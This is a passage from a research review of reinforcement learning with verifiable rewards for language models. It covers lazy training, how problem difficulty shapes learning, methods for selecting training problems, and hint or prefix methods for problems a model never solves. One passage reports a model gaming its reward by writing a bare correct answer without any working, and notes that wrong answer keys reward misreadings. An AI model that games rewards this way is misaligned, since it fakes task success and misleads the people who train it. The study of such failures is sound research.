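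Training on mostly common digits, or on all digits equally, reduced coverage. Training on mostly rare digits raised coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the classifier forgot the common ones. Coverage did not fall in a network that started from random parameters. The more uneven the digits were in the first stage, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare ones with GRPO, and the fewer of its parameters changed. Coverage means something quite different here than in a language model, because random guessing among ten digits finds the right one within 32 attempts 97% of the time.

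Nguyen and colleagues attribute these results to lazy training, in which the parameters move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of them:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after RLVR. In this regime, the network mostly reuses its existing features, so a hard problem that needs different ones takes much longer to learn.

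Nguyen and colleagues tested this on six publicly released language models. They calculated each model's linear approximation from its starting model and the change in its parameters, then compared the next-token probabilities of the real model and the approximation using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | KL divergence | Parameters unchanged |
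|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.052 | 79.3% |

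The approximation is at least a hundred times closer for the RLVR models than for the SFT models. RLVR also changed internal representations less than SFT did. The share of unchanged parameters is a weaker sign of lazy training, because it was higher in one of the SFT models than in two of the RLVR models.

These results are good evidence that the RLVR models stayed close to their starting points. They don't establish that the type of reward was the reason, because any small enough change to a network looks linear, and the SFT runs may have changed their models more. They also don't show that lazy training causes the poor progress on hard problems.

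Nguyen and colleagues measured the dot products between gradients in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that RLVR barely changed them. Those dot products determine how much an update affects other problems, so the result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, where that effect grew during training. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one tracked solutions that were becoming improbable. The log-probability of an improbable token tends to react more strongly to an update.

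### Training on hard problems alone

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all 7,500 training problems in MATH, sampled 64 answers to each problem from the trained model, and removed the problems it never solved. They divided the rest by success rate and trained new models on either the easy or the hard problems for 512 steps. They ran a smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, without the easy-only run. The table shows pass@128 on three test sets.

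| Model | Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Full | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Full | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
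| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Hard only | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

In all six comparisons, training on the full set gave a lower pass@128 than either training on hard problems alone or the base model. The evidence that training on hard problems extends coverage is much weaker. Hard-only training beat the base model on two of three test sets with Qwen and one of three with Llama, and the largest gain was 1.1 percentage points. The 0.2-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to one problem out of 500. Each result comes from one run.

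A simpler explanation for part of the pattern could be that training on hard problems changed the model little. Hard problems produced smaller gradients, and success on them hardly rose during training. A model that changes little will keep most of the base model's coverage whatever it trains on. But Nguyen and colleagues also looked separately at problems that the base model never solved. On these, pass@128 rose steadily with hard-only training, and more than with the full set, so the model did learn something from the hard problems.

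As hard-only training continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, pass@128 over all test problems and the success rate on MATH-500 both fell, and the linear approximation became less accurate. But pass@128 on the problems that the base model had never solved kept rising. The overall decline came mainly from forgetting problems that the base model could already solve, so training on hard problems also interferes with performance on easy ones.

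Nguyen and colleagues use this to explain why long RLVR training extends coverage in some studies and shrinks it in others. On a task that is new to the model, the model has little to forget, so gains on unsolved problems outweigh the losses. On familiar mathematics, forgetting can outweigh those gains. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving a language model both kinds of task.

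### Why easy problems help in some experiments and hurt in others

The explanation with the best experimental support is that easy problems help when they require the same skill as the hard ones. Multiplication uses the same procedure at every length Huang and colleagues tested. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, the small graphs that did not help were ones the model could solve with a shortcut.

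Results on transfer also suggest that training on some problems helps with others when they share skills. Yang found that giving the model a teacher's derivation raised success on the physics problems it covered from 12% to 59%, but did not help with neighboring problems. Learning to finish within the token limit did carry over, because every problem requires it. Fixing software bugs also seems to depend on widely shared skills, since Decugis and colleagues saw as much improvement on new bugs as on those in the training set. However, none of these studies varied skill overlap step by step while keeping difficulty fixed, though the two-problem test in *POPE* comes closest.

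Results also depend on whether a study measures how quickly a model improves or the level it finally reaches. *POPE* measured both and found that mixing in easy problems sped up early progress on the hard set but later held it back, so the mixture would have looked better in a shorter run.

The effect of adding easier problems also depends on how well a model does when trained on hard problems alone. Prakash and Buvanesh's model never solved the large graph without easier problems, so adding them could hardly make its results worse. In *POPE*, training on hard problems alone worked fairly well, so adding easier ones could do more harm. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training on hard problems alone also worked fairly well in the arithmetic experiment by Ran-Milo and colleagues, and adding simpler ones still raised accuracy considerably.

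The size of the difficulty gap may also contribute. *POPE* mixed problems that had a 30% success rate with problems below 1% and included nothing in between. The worse result with the 60% problems fits this explanation, but Qu and colleagues did not test whether filling the gap would help. In Huang and colleagues' theory, easy problems that are too far from the hard ones stop helping but do no harm, so the gap alone can't explain why the mixture did worse than hard problems alone. Something else must also contribute, such as conflicting updates or too few rollouts for the hard problems.

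The effect of training length is mostly conjecture. A longer run might recover if easy problems lose their influence once the model solves them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study of a synthetic task, pass@16 on new problems was still rising at the end of training, and the model learned to solve hard problems that the base model could practically never solve, even with 1,024 attempts. But in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, coverage on mathematics kept falling after it dropped below the base model's, and in the earlier version of *POPE*, the share of unsolved problems grew late in the run. The longer runs in the primacy-bias study used only hard problems, so they can't show whether a model trained on a mixture would eventually catch up.

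## At what level of difficulty does training help most?

A model learns most per rollout from problems it solves sometimes, but training only on such problems doesn't necessarily produce the best model. In most experiments that compare difficulty levels, training only on problems far beyond the model's ability works poorly. Results are mixed on whether finer selection by difficulty works better than choosing problems at random. The models in these experiments had 0.1 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the problems were mathematical.

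### Inside, just beyond and far beyond pretraining

Nobody knows exactly which problems an ordinary language model's pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems. A program generates a set of quantities that depend on one another, then presents them as a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. In the evaluation, an attempt counts as correct only if every intermediate quantity and the final answer are right, so a lucky guess at the final answer doesn't count.

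Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations) and tested the resulting models on three difficulty bands.

| Band | Operations | Base model, 128 attempts | Effect of RLVR on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside pretraining | 2–10 | Solves nearly all | None, whatever the training range |
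| Just beyond | 11–14 | Solves some | Rises after training on 11–14 |
| Far beyond | 15–20 | Solves almost none | Rises after training on 11–14 |

Inside the pretraining range, RLVR clearly improved pass@1. Pass@128 stayed flat there, but it had almost no room to rise, so this is weak evidence about whether easy problems can extend coverage in general. Beyond that range, the largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. The training reward rose on problems with 9–12 and 11–14 operations and stalled on the other two ranges. Training on 11–14 operations improved the model's predictions on problems with 15–20 operations more than training on 17–20 did.

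The best difficulty range depends on what the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues kept the RLVR problems at 11–14 operations and varied the pretraining data. RLVR helped most when the hardest problems in the pretraining range made up 20% of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 on the far band by more than 22 points. With a larger share of those problems, the base model was better and RLVR added less.

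This setting is favorable to transfer, as multiplication was, because longer problems combine the same operations as shorter ones.

### How much the model must already know

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a subject a model must see in pretraining before RLVR can build on it. One story setting appeared in pretraining problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations. A second appeared only in two-operation problems, which made up between 0% and 10% of the data. RLVR then used both settings equally, at all lengths.

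When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn it through RLVR. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. One percent is a small share, but it amounts to 100 million tokens of very simple problems.

The 1% threshold is not general either. In another experiment, the second setting again made up only 0.1% of pretraining, but its problems covered all lengths. The model improved considerably on that setting even when RLVR included none of its problems. When pretraining instead included 1% of two-operation problems, RLVR on the first setting alone hardly helped with the second. About a tenth of the RLVR problems had to come from the second setting, and this raised pass@128 on that setting by more than 76 points. The variety of pretraining examples therefore matters as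 well as their number, and the choice of RLVR problems can partly make up for a gap in pretraining.

### Easy, medium and hard problems from one training set

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares difficulty levels on real mathematics problems. The base model attempted each MATH training problem eight times. A problem was easy if the model solved it every time, hard if it never did, and medium otherwise. The table gives average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training on each subset.

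| Base model | No training | Full set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9% | 37.6% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1% | 46.7% | 43.0% | 47.6% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 19.7% |

Training on hard problems alone was clearly the worst choice for both Qwen models. The evidence that medium problems beat the full set is much weaker, since the advantage is below one point in every row. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the advantage is 0.45 points and depends on a single problem on AIME 2024. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 0.67 points to the five-benchmark average. The study also gives a second full-set average for the same model, 36.7%, which differs from the first by more than 0.45 points. The DeepSeek model did not improve on average with any subset.

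The eight-attempt rule used here also counts as "hard" some problems that other studies would place at the edge of competence. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 92% of the time, yet solves the problem at least once in 128 attempts 72% of the time. Some problems in the 11–14 range, where Zhang and colleagues saw their best results, could therefore count as hard under this rule.

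The study then trained the smaller Qwen model on a single problem per run, using ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. Easy and medium problems generally preserved or improved benchmark accuracy. Results for hard problems varied widely. The model never earned a reward on three of them, and training on one lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 64% to 48%. Training on another produced the best five-benchmark average of all 30 runs, but its reward was already 0.43 at the start, so it was probably not a hard problem. The easy and medium groups also overlapped, with starting rewards of 0.70 to 0.88 for easy problems and 0.59 to 0.81 for medium ones.

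On one hard geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote the correct answer, 40, without any working, and the verifier rewarded it. Over 58 training steps on that problem, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. The model had learned to skip the computation that other problems required, and its benchmark accuracy fell soon afterward. Training on other hard problems led it to repeat answers.

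Some problems were hard only because the answer key was wrong. One asks for the cost of a 14-day supply of pills, but the key gives the cost for a single day, so a model is rewarded for misreading the question rather than for solving it correctly. A developer who collects the problems that a model never solves will tend to collect such errors too.

The study also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training on medium problems strengthened features linked to both calculation and multi-step reasoning. Training on hard problems strengthened many features but suppressed more existing reasoning features than training on the other subsets did. This fits the unstable results, although the feature changes may not have caused any drop in accuracy.

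### How developers aim at the edge

The simplest method is to generate the rollouts first and then check whether they were useful. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this with a step called dynamic sampling. It discards every group whose rewards are all equal, then draws more problems until the batch is full. Refilling the batch makes the update stronger, whereas discarding alone would change little because the advantages in the discarded groups are already zero.

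Refilling the batch also takes extra rollouts. If a share $m$ of groups is mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures, a full batch takes $1/m$ times as many rollouts. With groups of eight, that is 1.8 times as many for problems with a 10% success rate, 13 times for 1% and 125 times for 0.1%. When Agrawal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model started training on DAPO-MATH, all eight rollouts failed on 79% of problems. Refilling the batch would have taken at least 4.8 times as many rollouts, though their short token limit made failures more common.

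Online difficulty filtering, by Bae and colleagues, concentrates on problems of intermediate difficulty, so it also avoids those that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. LILO, by Foster and colleagues, favors problems with a high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. This score ranks the problems that the model solves only some of the time, as well as separating them from those it always or never solves, but it requires an estimate of $p$. Mahrooghi and colleagues place LILO among the methods that identify uninformative problems only after spending compute on their rollouts.

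A developer can avoid generating extra rollouts by reusing those from training. MoPPS keeps a running estimate of the success rate on each problem, which works best if problems come up repeatedly. The self-evolving curriculum and DUMP work with categories of problems instead. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) implements DUMP by recording the average absolute advantage in each category, adding a bonus for rarely sampled categories, and giving those with high totals a larger share of the next batch. For a problem with success rate $p$, GRPO's average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the method favors categories with many problems near a success rate of one half. It cannot pick out a useful problem within a low-scoring category.

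Goldilocks RL, by Mahrooghi and colleagues, predicts difficulty from the text of a problem, even if the model has never attempted it.

1. Draw eight candidate problems at random.
2. Have a smaller language model, the selector, predict how much the rewards on each candidate would vary.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest prediction 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that the selector can discover problems it has underrated.
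4. Generate 16 rollouts on the chosen problem and use them for GRPO.
5. Add the observed standard deviation of the rewards to the selector's own training data, and retrain it periodically.

The selector has 0.6 billion parameters and runs on one of eight GPUs. To keep the hardware equal, Mahrooghi and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO all eight and reduced the batch size for Goldilocks by an eighth. The table shows accuracy after long training on OpenMathReasoning, a set of more than three million problems. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) also uses a predictor, but PCL predicts each problem's success rate and picks problems whose predicted rate is near a target.

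| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Steps Goldilocks saved in reaching GRPO's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

Because the batches were smaller, the percentage saving was larger in rollouts than in steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed about 37% fewer rollouts. Four repeated runs of that model averaged 44.5% with Goldilocks (standard deviation 0.3) and 40.3% with GRPO (standard deviation 0.6), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

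On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks beat GRPO by 0.3 to 4.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, MoPPS reached 38.9%, against 36.0% for Goldilocks and 33.6% for GRPO. PCL did worse than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons across the two datasets. Aiming at intermediate problems evidently isn't enough to improve results, and how a method estimates difficulty can matter more than the difficulty it targets.

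### Does selection beat uniform sampling?

Liang and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of these methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-base on 15,000 mathematics, logic and science problems for 300 steps, using 13 configurations with 12 random seeds each, and tested every model on 12 benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised the average score from 42.0% to 49.8%.

None of the eight methods that selected or reweighted rollouts reliably improved on uniform sampling. Their average differences from it ranged from −0.90 to +0.08 points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The difficulty filter had the highest average, with an interval from −0.67 to +0.82. Methods that adjusted the mixture of subjects averaged 0.16 to 0.61 points above a fixed mixture, but those intervals included zero as well. DUMP came closest to excluding zero, with an interval from −0.02 to +1.25.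 Its average score was still slightly below that of the main uniform runs, which also used equal shares of the three subjects.

Small studies can easily mislead on this question. The method that led after three seeds fell below uniform sampling after twelve. Rankings also depended on the choice of benchmarks. In a separate set of runs on an instruction-tuned model, Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations on all 12 benchmarks and again on a mathematics-heavy set of six. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33.

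This result is compatible with the gains from Goldilocks, because the filters that Liang and colleagues tested act after the rollouts and don't refill the batch. Their difficulty filter keeps a group of five rollouts only if two or three succeed. At a success rate of 10%, 41% of groups contain both successes and failures, but the filter keeps only 8% of groups, discarding most of the learning signal. Goldilocks replaces unpromising problems before generating rollouts. It selects from millions of problems, and its training ran for at least 13,400 steps on OpenMathReasoning. Its tests also used problems from the same source as its training set.

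Liang and colleagues note that their experiment does not rule out gains from longer training or other kinds of methods. In smaller tests with three seeds, the difficulty filter lowered scores by 0.8 points on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but raised them by 1.2 points on a model with 14 billion. Larger models may benefit more, or the difference may be noise. Singh and colleagues, whose method was not in that comparison, chose problems before generating rollouts and still improved accuracy in only some settings.

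### Closeness to success is a weak predictor

Selecting problems at the edge of what a model can solve makes sense if the model is about to learn the problems it already solves occasionally. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested this idea on 18 models, nearly all trained with reinforcement learning. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan measured how much each trained model's success rate had risen on competition problems that its base model solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts.

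A weak correlation could mean that the predictor is poor or that the outcome is unpredictable. To distinguish these, Duan checked how well separate training runs agreed on which problems improved. They agreed enough that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. The correlation for the base model's success rate was only 0.19 with one base model and 0.29 with the other, accounting for roughly 4% and 10% of the predictable variation. The best single predictor was the success rate of a larger model from the same family. The best available predictor, whether one signal or several combined, accounted for 30% and 24% of the predictable variation, respectively.

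The results of a previous training run predicted a new run's gains better than all the other signals combined. Predictions from a single trained model from another group had a correlation of 0.52 with the new gains for the first base model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the other signals. The pattern of gains was specific to the base model rather than a property of the problems, since average gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25.

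Duan suggests that weak closeness signals are one reason for the null result in *DataFlex-RL*. That is plausible, but the two studies measure different things. Duan screened the test problems against the main public training sets, so the study shows which problems a model improves on after training on others, not which problems are worth training on. Decugis and colleagues found that most of the improvement on a software bug came from training on other bugs, so training on a problem can help a model a lot even if the model improves little on that problem.

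Success rates also varied little among the problems in Duan's main analysis, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But the correlation was just as weak, at 0.11, for problems that the first base model solved between 10% and 50% of the time.

### Speed, pass@1 and coverage

"Helps most" can mean that training is faster, that single attempts succeed more often, or that the model solves more problems when allowed many attempts. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) separates the last two by scoring training data on both average accuracy over N attempts and pass@N.

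The evidence that training on problems of intermediate difficulty helps is strongest for training speed. Goldilocks reached GRPO's final accuracy in fewer steps on all five models and both datasets. It is less clear whether Goldilocks would also reach a higher final accuracy, because the runs ended at a fixed number of steps. GRPO might have caught up later, as training on hard problems alone did in *POPE*.

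For pass@1, the safest conclusion is that a training set should not consist only of problems the model almost never solves. In the sample-difficulty study, removing those problems from a mixed set improved results by less than a point, and Liang and colleagues found no reliable gain from finer selection after the rollouts.

Training on harder problems can be better for coverage. Training on hard problems alone gave the lowest average pass@1 in the sample-difficulty study, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments it preserved pass@128 better than training on the full set did. Their hard set excluded problems that an already trained model had failed 64 times, which probably removed many impossible or faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within several, and repeating the check as the model improves. Allowing more attempts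 lets harder problems into the training set, but a check with 128 attempts requires 16 times as many rollouts as one with eight.

Even with the same training problems, the best way to divide computing between training stages can depend on how the model is tested. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of computing between RLVR and mid-training, a stage in which the model learns from worked solutions as it does in pretraining. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending 20% of the budget on RLVR gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that length. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, pass@1 was highest with 80% spent on RLVR, and with larger budgets pass@128 was highest with 100% spent on RLVR.

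## How can a model be trained on problems it never solves?

A model that never solves a problem gets no learning signal from it, so training longer on that problem alone does not help. Researchers have tried five alternatives, mostly on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: letting the model make more attempts, starting it from part of a solution, rewarding partial success, training it to imitate a worked solution, and having it practice on problems it has written itself. By "never", they mean no success, or almost none, within a fixed number of attempts, from 8 to 512 depending on the study.

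Training directly on pass@k does not replace these remedies. In *POPE*, it did not make more hard problems solvable, and larger values of *k* gave worse results than ordinary training.

### More attempts

Noukhovitch's Never Give Up (September 2026) keeps sampling problems the model has not yet solved, whereas dynamic sampling discards groups in which every rollout fails. The model gets no help with any problem it eventually solves, so there is no help to remove later.

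A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get its first success. That is about 330 attempts at 0.3%, the average rate on Zhu and Han's 147 hardest problems, and 100,000 at 0.001%.

Rare successes are also more likely to be flukes. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Suppose a model guesses whenever it is stuck and finds a real solution once in 100,000 attempts. About 99% of the rewarded rollouts will then be guesses, and more sampling doesn't change that share.

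### Starting partway through a solution

Giving a model part of a solution makes it much more likely to succeed. If each step is right 90% of the time, a model completes a 50-step solution 0.5% of the time. Given the first 25 steps, it succeeds 7% of the time, and the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 4% to 45%. In this example, supplying half of the steps changes the success rate from $p$ to $\sqrt{p}$. *QuestA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result, that a suitable hint can reduce the number of samples a problem needs from about $1/p$ to nearly $1/\sqrt{p}$.

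They selected 26,000 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in eight attempts. Each problem came with a solution by DeepSeek-R1. They added the first half of R1's final write-up to each problem as a hint, leaving out R1's long exploratory reasoning. They then trained two models with GRPO and tested them without hints. The table shows pass@1 on AIME 2025 and the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

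| Model | AIME 2025 | With QuestA | Five-benchmark average | With QuestA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 31.4% | 35.9% | 36.3% | 42.8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 49.5% | 59.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% |

The DeepScaleR comparison is more informative because both versions continued from the same checkpoint, one with QuestA and the other with the final training stage used by DeepScaleR's developers. The Nemotron result is compared only with the starting model, so some of the ten-point gain may come from 500 more steps of reinforcement learning rather than from the hints.

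Coverage also rose slightly. Out of 60 AIME problems, the number left unsolved after 32 attempts fell from 18 to 14 for DeepScaleR and from 11 to 9 for Nemotron, and both models still solved every problem they had solved before. But many of the training problems were probably hard rather than unsolvable. A problem with a 10% success rate would be selected 81% of the time, and the model used for selection was weaker than Nemotron.

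*POPE* uses a stricter test, with 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Qu and colleagues added a short opening section from a human solution to each hard problem and told the model to build on it. They trained the model on both the guided and the original versions. When tested without guidance, the model solved 10% more of the original hard problems within 16 attempts than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Reliability improved less, with pass@1 at 15.5%, compared with 13.6% for training on the hard problems alone.

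The paper also reports scores of up to 58% on AIME 2025, ten points above the base model. This is weak evidence that guidance itself caused the gain, because the unguided mixtures of hard and easy problems reached 57% and 62%.

### Reusing a rare success

PrefixRL, by Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, does not need a human solution. It works as follows.

1. Sample from the base model until it solves each hard problem once, and store the solution.
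2. Cut the stored solution at several points, chosen so that the base model has a reasonable chance of finishing from there.
3. Run reinforcement learning on the original problems and on versions that include one of these prefixes.
4. Update the model only on the tokens it writes itself, never on the prefix.

This method finds a rare success once and then uses it many times. For a problem with a success rate of one in 2,000, finding that success takes 2,000 attempts on average. In ordinary GRPO with groups of eight, the same problem would produce a mixed group about once every 250 visits, and each success would contribute to only one update.

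A solution prefix is of little use if the developer cuts it off just before the key idea, such as the use of a particular lemma. On five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero as the prefix grew, then jumped once the prefix included that idea.

Setlur and colleagues used PrefixRL to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B on problems that it almost never solved in 512 attempts. The strongest alternative was SFT on the stored solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, including the initial sampling, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was over three times as high, a gain of more than 45 percentage points. PrefixRL reached the alternative's accuracy with half the compute and scored 12 points higher on AIME 2025. Prefixes from a Qwen model gave similar gains, so the solutions don't have to come from the model being trained.

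The paper's first theoretical result is that adding prefixed problems does not change the goal. Any model that does best on the combined training set also does best on the original problems, provided the stored solutions are correct and some model of the same kind could produce them. The second result is that, in the worst case, the number of samples ordinary reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while the number PrefixRL needs grows only polynomially. PrefixRL can learn the last steps first, from the longest prefixes, and then work backward.

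The bound on PrefixRL's error depends on the KL divergence between the base model and a model $\mu$ that produces the stored solutions. If $\mu$ is the base model restricted to its correct rollouts, each correct rollout becomes $1/p$ times as probable, where $p$ is the base model's success rate, so the divergence is $\log(1/p)$. That is only 7.6 for a success rate of one in 2,000. However, the theorem formally assumes that $\mu$ produces the one stored solution with certainty. Such a model could be much farther from the base model, so the bound may not depend on $p$ this mildly.

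### Why success with a prefix can carry over

At test time the model has to begin from nothing, so training it to finish solutions may seem to miss the hard part. A simple calculation shows why it can still help. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model reaches a useful halfway point without help, and $v$ the probability that it succeeds from there. If this is its only route to the answer, its unaided success rate is

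$$p = \rho\,v$$

Training with prefixes raises $v$. If $\rho$ is 1% and $v$ rises from 5% to 80%, the unaided success rate rises from 0.05% to 0.8%, and the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.4% to 6%. The original problems then provide a training signal without prefixes, which can raise $\rho$ as well. This is a good reason to keep them in the training set, as POPE and PrefixRL do.

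But this can't be the whole explanation, because Setlur and colleagues also found large gains on the original problems after training only on prefixed ones, an effect they call back-generalization. The same parameters produce the beginning and end of a solution, so training on the end also changes what the model writes at the beginning.

*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the earlier version of *POPE*, suggests how this could happen. A reasoning model given a partial solution tends to restate it in its own words before continuing. The restatement is part of the rollout, so rewarding a correct answer makes it more probable too, and the model practices writing the idea as well as using it. The later version adds that models often backtrack and reconsider the guidance, which takes them through situations they would also encounter without it.

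An experiment by Setlur and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model on one problem with a related problem and its solution in the prompt. Although the model was never rewarded for solving the related problem, it improved on that problem considerably more than it did after training on the first problem alone.

In controlled tests where the prefix contained a poor strategy, the model trained with PrefixRL learned to reject that strategy rather than simply memorize the prefix. It did so with less compute than ordinary reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards help the model learn which strategies fail.

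Too much help can prevent transfer. If the prefix leaves only routine work, the model succeeds without practicing anything it would need on its own. The earlier version of *POPE* therefore recommends the shortest prefix that produces some successes. The gain can also be narrow. Yang's model improved on the physics problems that a supplied derivation covered, but not on related ones.

### Hints that the model writes itself

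Some problems have a known answer but no written solution. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced NuRL, a method that uses the answer to create a hint. Before training, the model receives each problem with its answer and explains why the answer is right. It then condenses the explanation into a short hint that names the knowledge needed without giving the steps or the answer.

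During training, the model first makes eight attempts without the hint. If all of them fail, it makes eight more, seven with the hint and one without. The attempt without the hint makes it less likely that all eight succeed, which would also leave no training signal. Chen and colleagues started using hints only after ordinary GRPO had stopped improving the model.

The table shows average pass@1 on six benchmarks, with no hints at test time.

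| Model | GRPO | NuRL, own hints | NuRL, hints from o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.9% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 42.6% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 79.3% | 80.1% | 80.7% |

The gains are modest but appear on all three models. GRPO had 16 rollouts per problem from the start, so it had at least as many attempts as NuRL.

Hints raised the Llama model's MATH-500 score above GRPO's 56.9% only when they came late in training and only after eight failures. The model then scored 58.0%. With hints from the start of training, again only after eight failures, it scored 56.1%. Giving hints on every problem lowered the score to about 53%, whether they came early or late.

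In NuRL, results were worse the more a hint revealed. Abstract hints worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then a full explanation. Giving the answer did the most harm, because the model learned to copy it. This ranking is compatible with QuestA, where half of a solution worked well, because the two studies used different models and NuRL's model wrote its own hints.

NuRL's effect on coverage is harder to judge. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GRPO lowered pass@1024 from the base model's 67% to about 64%, while NuRL raised it to 70% with its own hints and to 95% with o4-mini's. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that guessed at random would find the right answer to practically every question within 1,024 attempts. The jump to 95% may mean that the model learned more science, or only that its wrong answers became more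 varied. The training data give stronger evidence of progress. With NuRL, the share of problems that the Qwen model solved at least once without hints rose along with the share it solved with them, while GRPO's share stayed near 66%.

### Credit for partial success

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a program that fails one test out of twenty gets the same score as one that fails all twenty. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested training in which a model first gets credit for partial success.

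Sun and colleagues took their task from *Manufactoria*, a puzzle game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept exactly the tapes that contain a given color pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO made no progress.

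Training then ran in two phases. In the first, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. It rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. In the second phase, only a program that passed every test earned a reward. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. The final model also solved practically all of 100 new puzzles from the same family. The partial credit affected only the reward, so nothing has to be removed at test time.

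Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. But the same curve can arise without any sudden discovery. When successes are rare, the chance of a mixed group is proportional to $p$, so the log-odds rise at a speed proportional to $p$. For small $p$, the success rate then follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - c\,p_0\,t}$$

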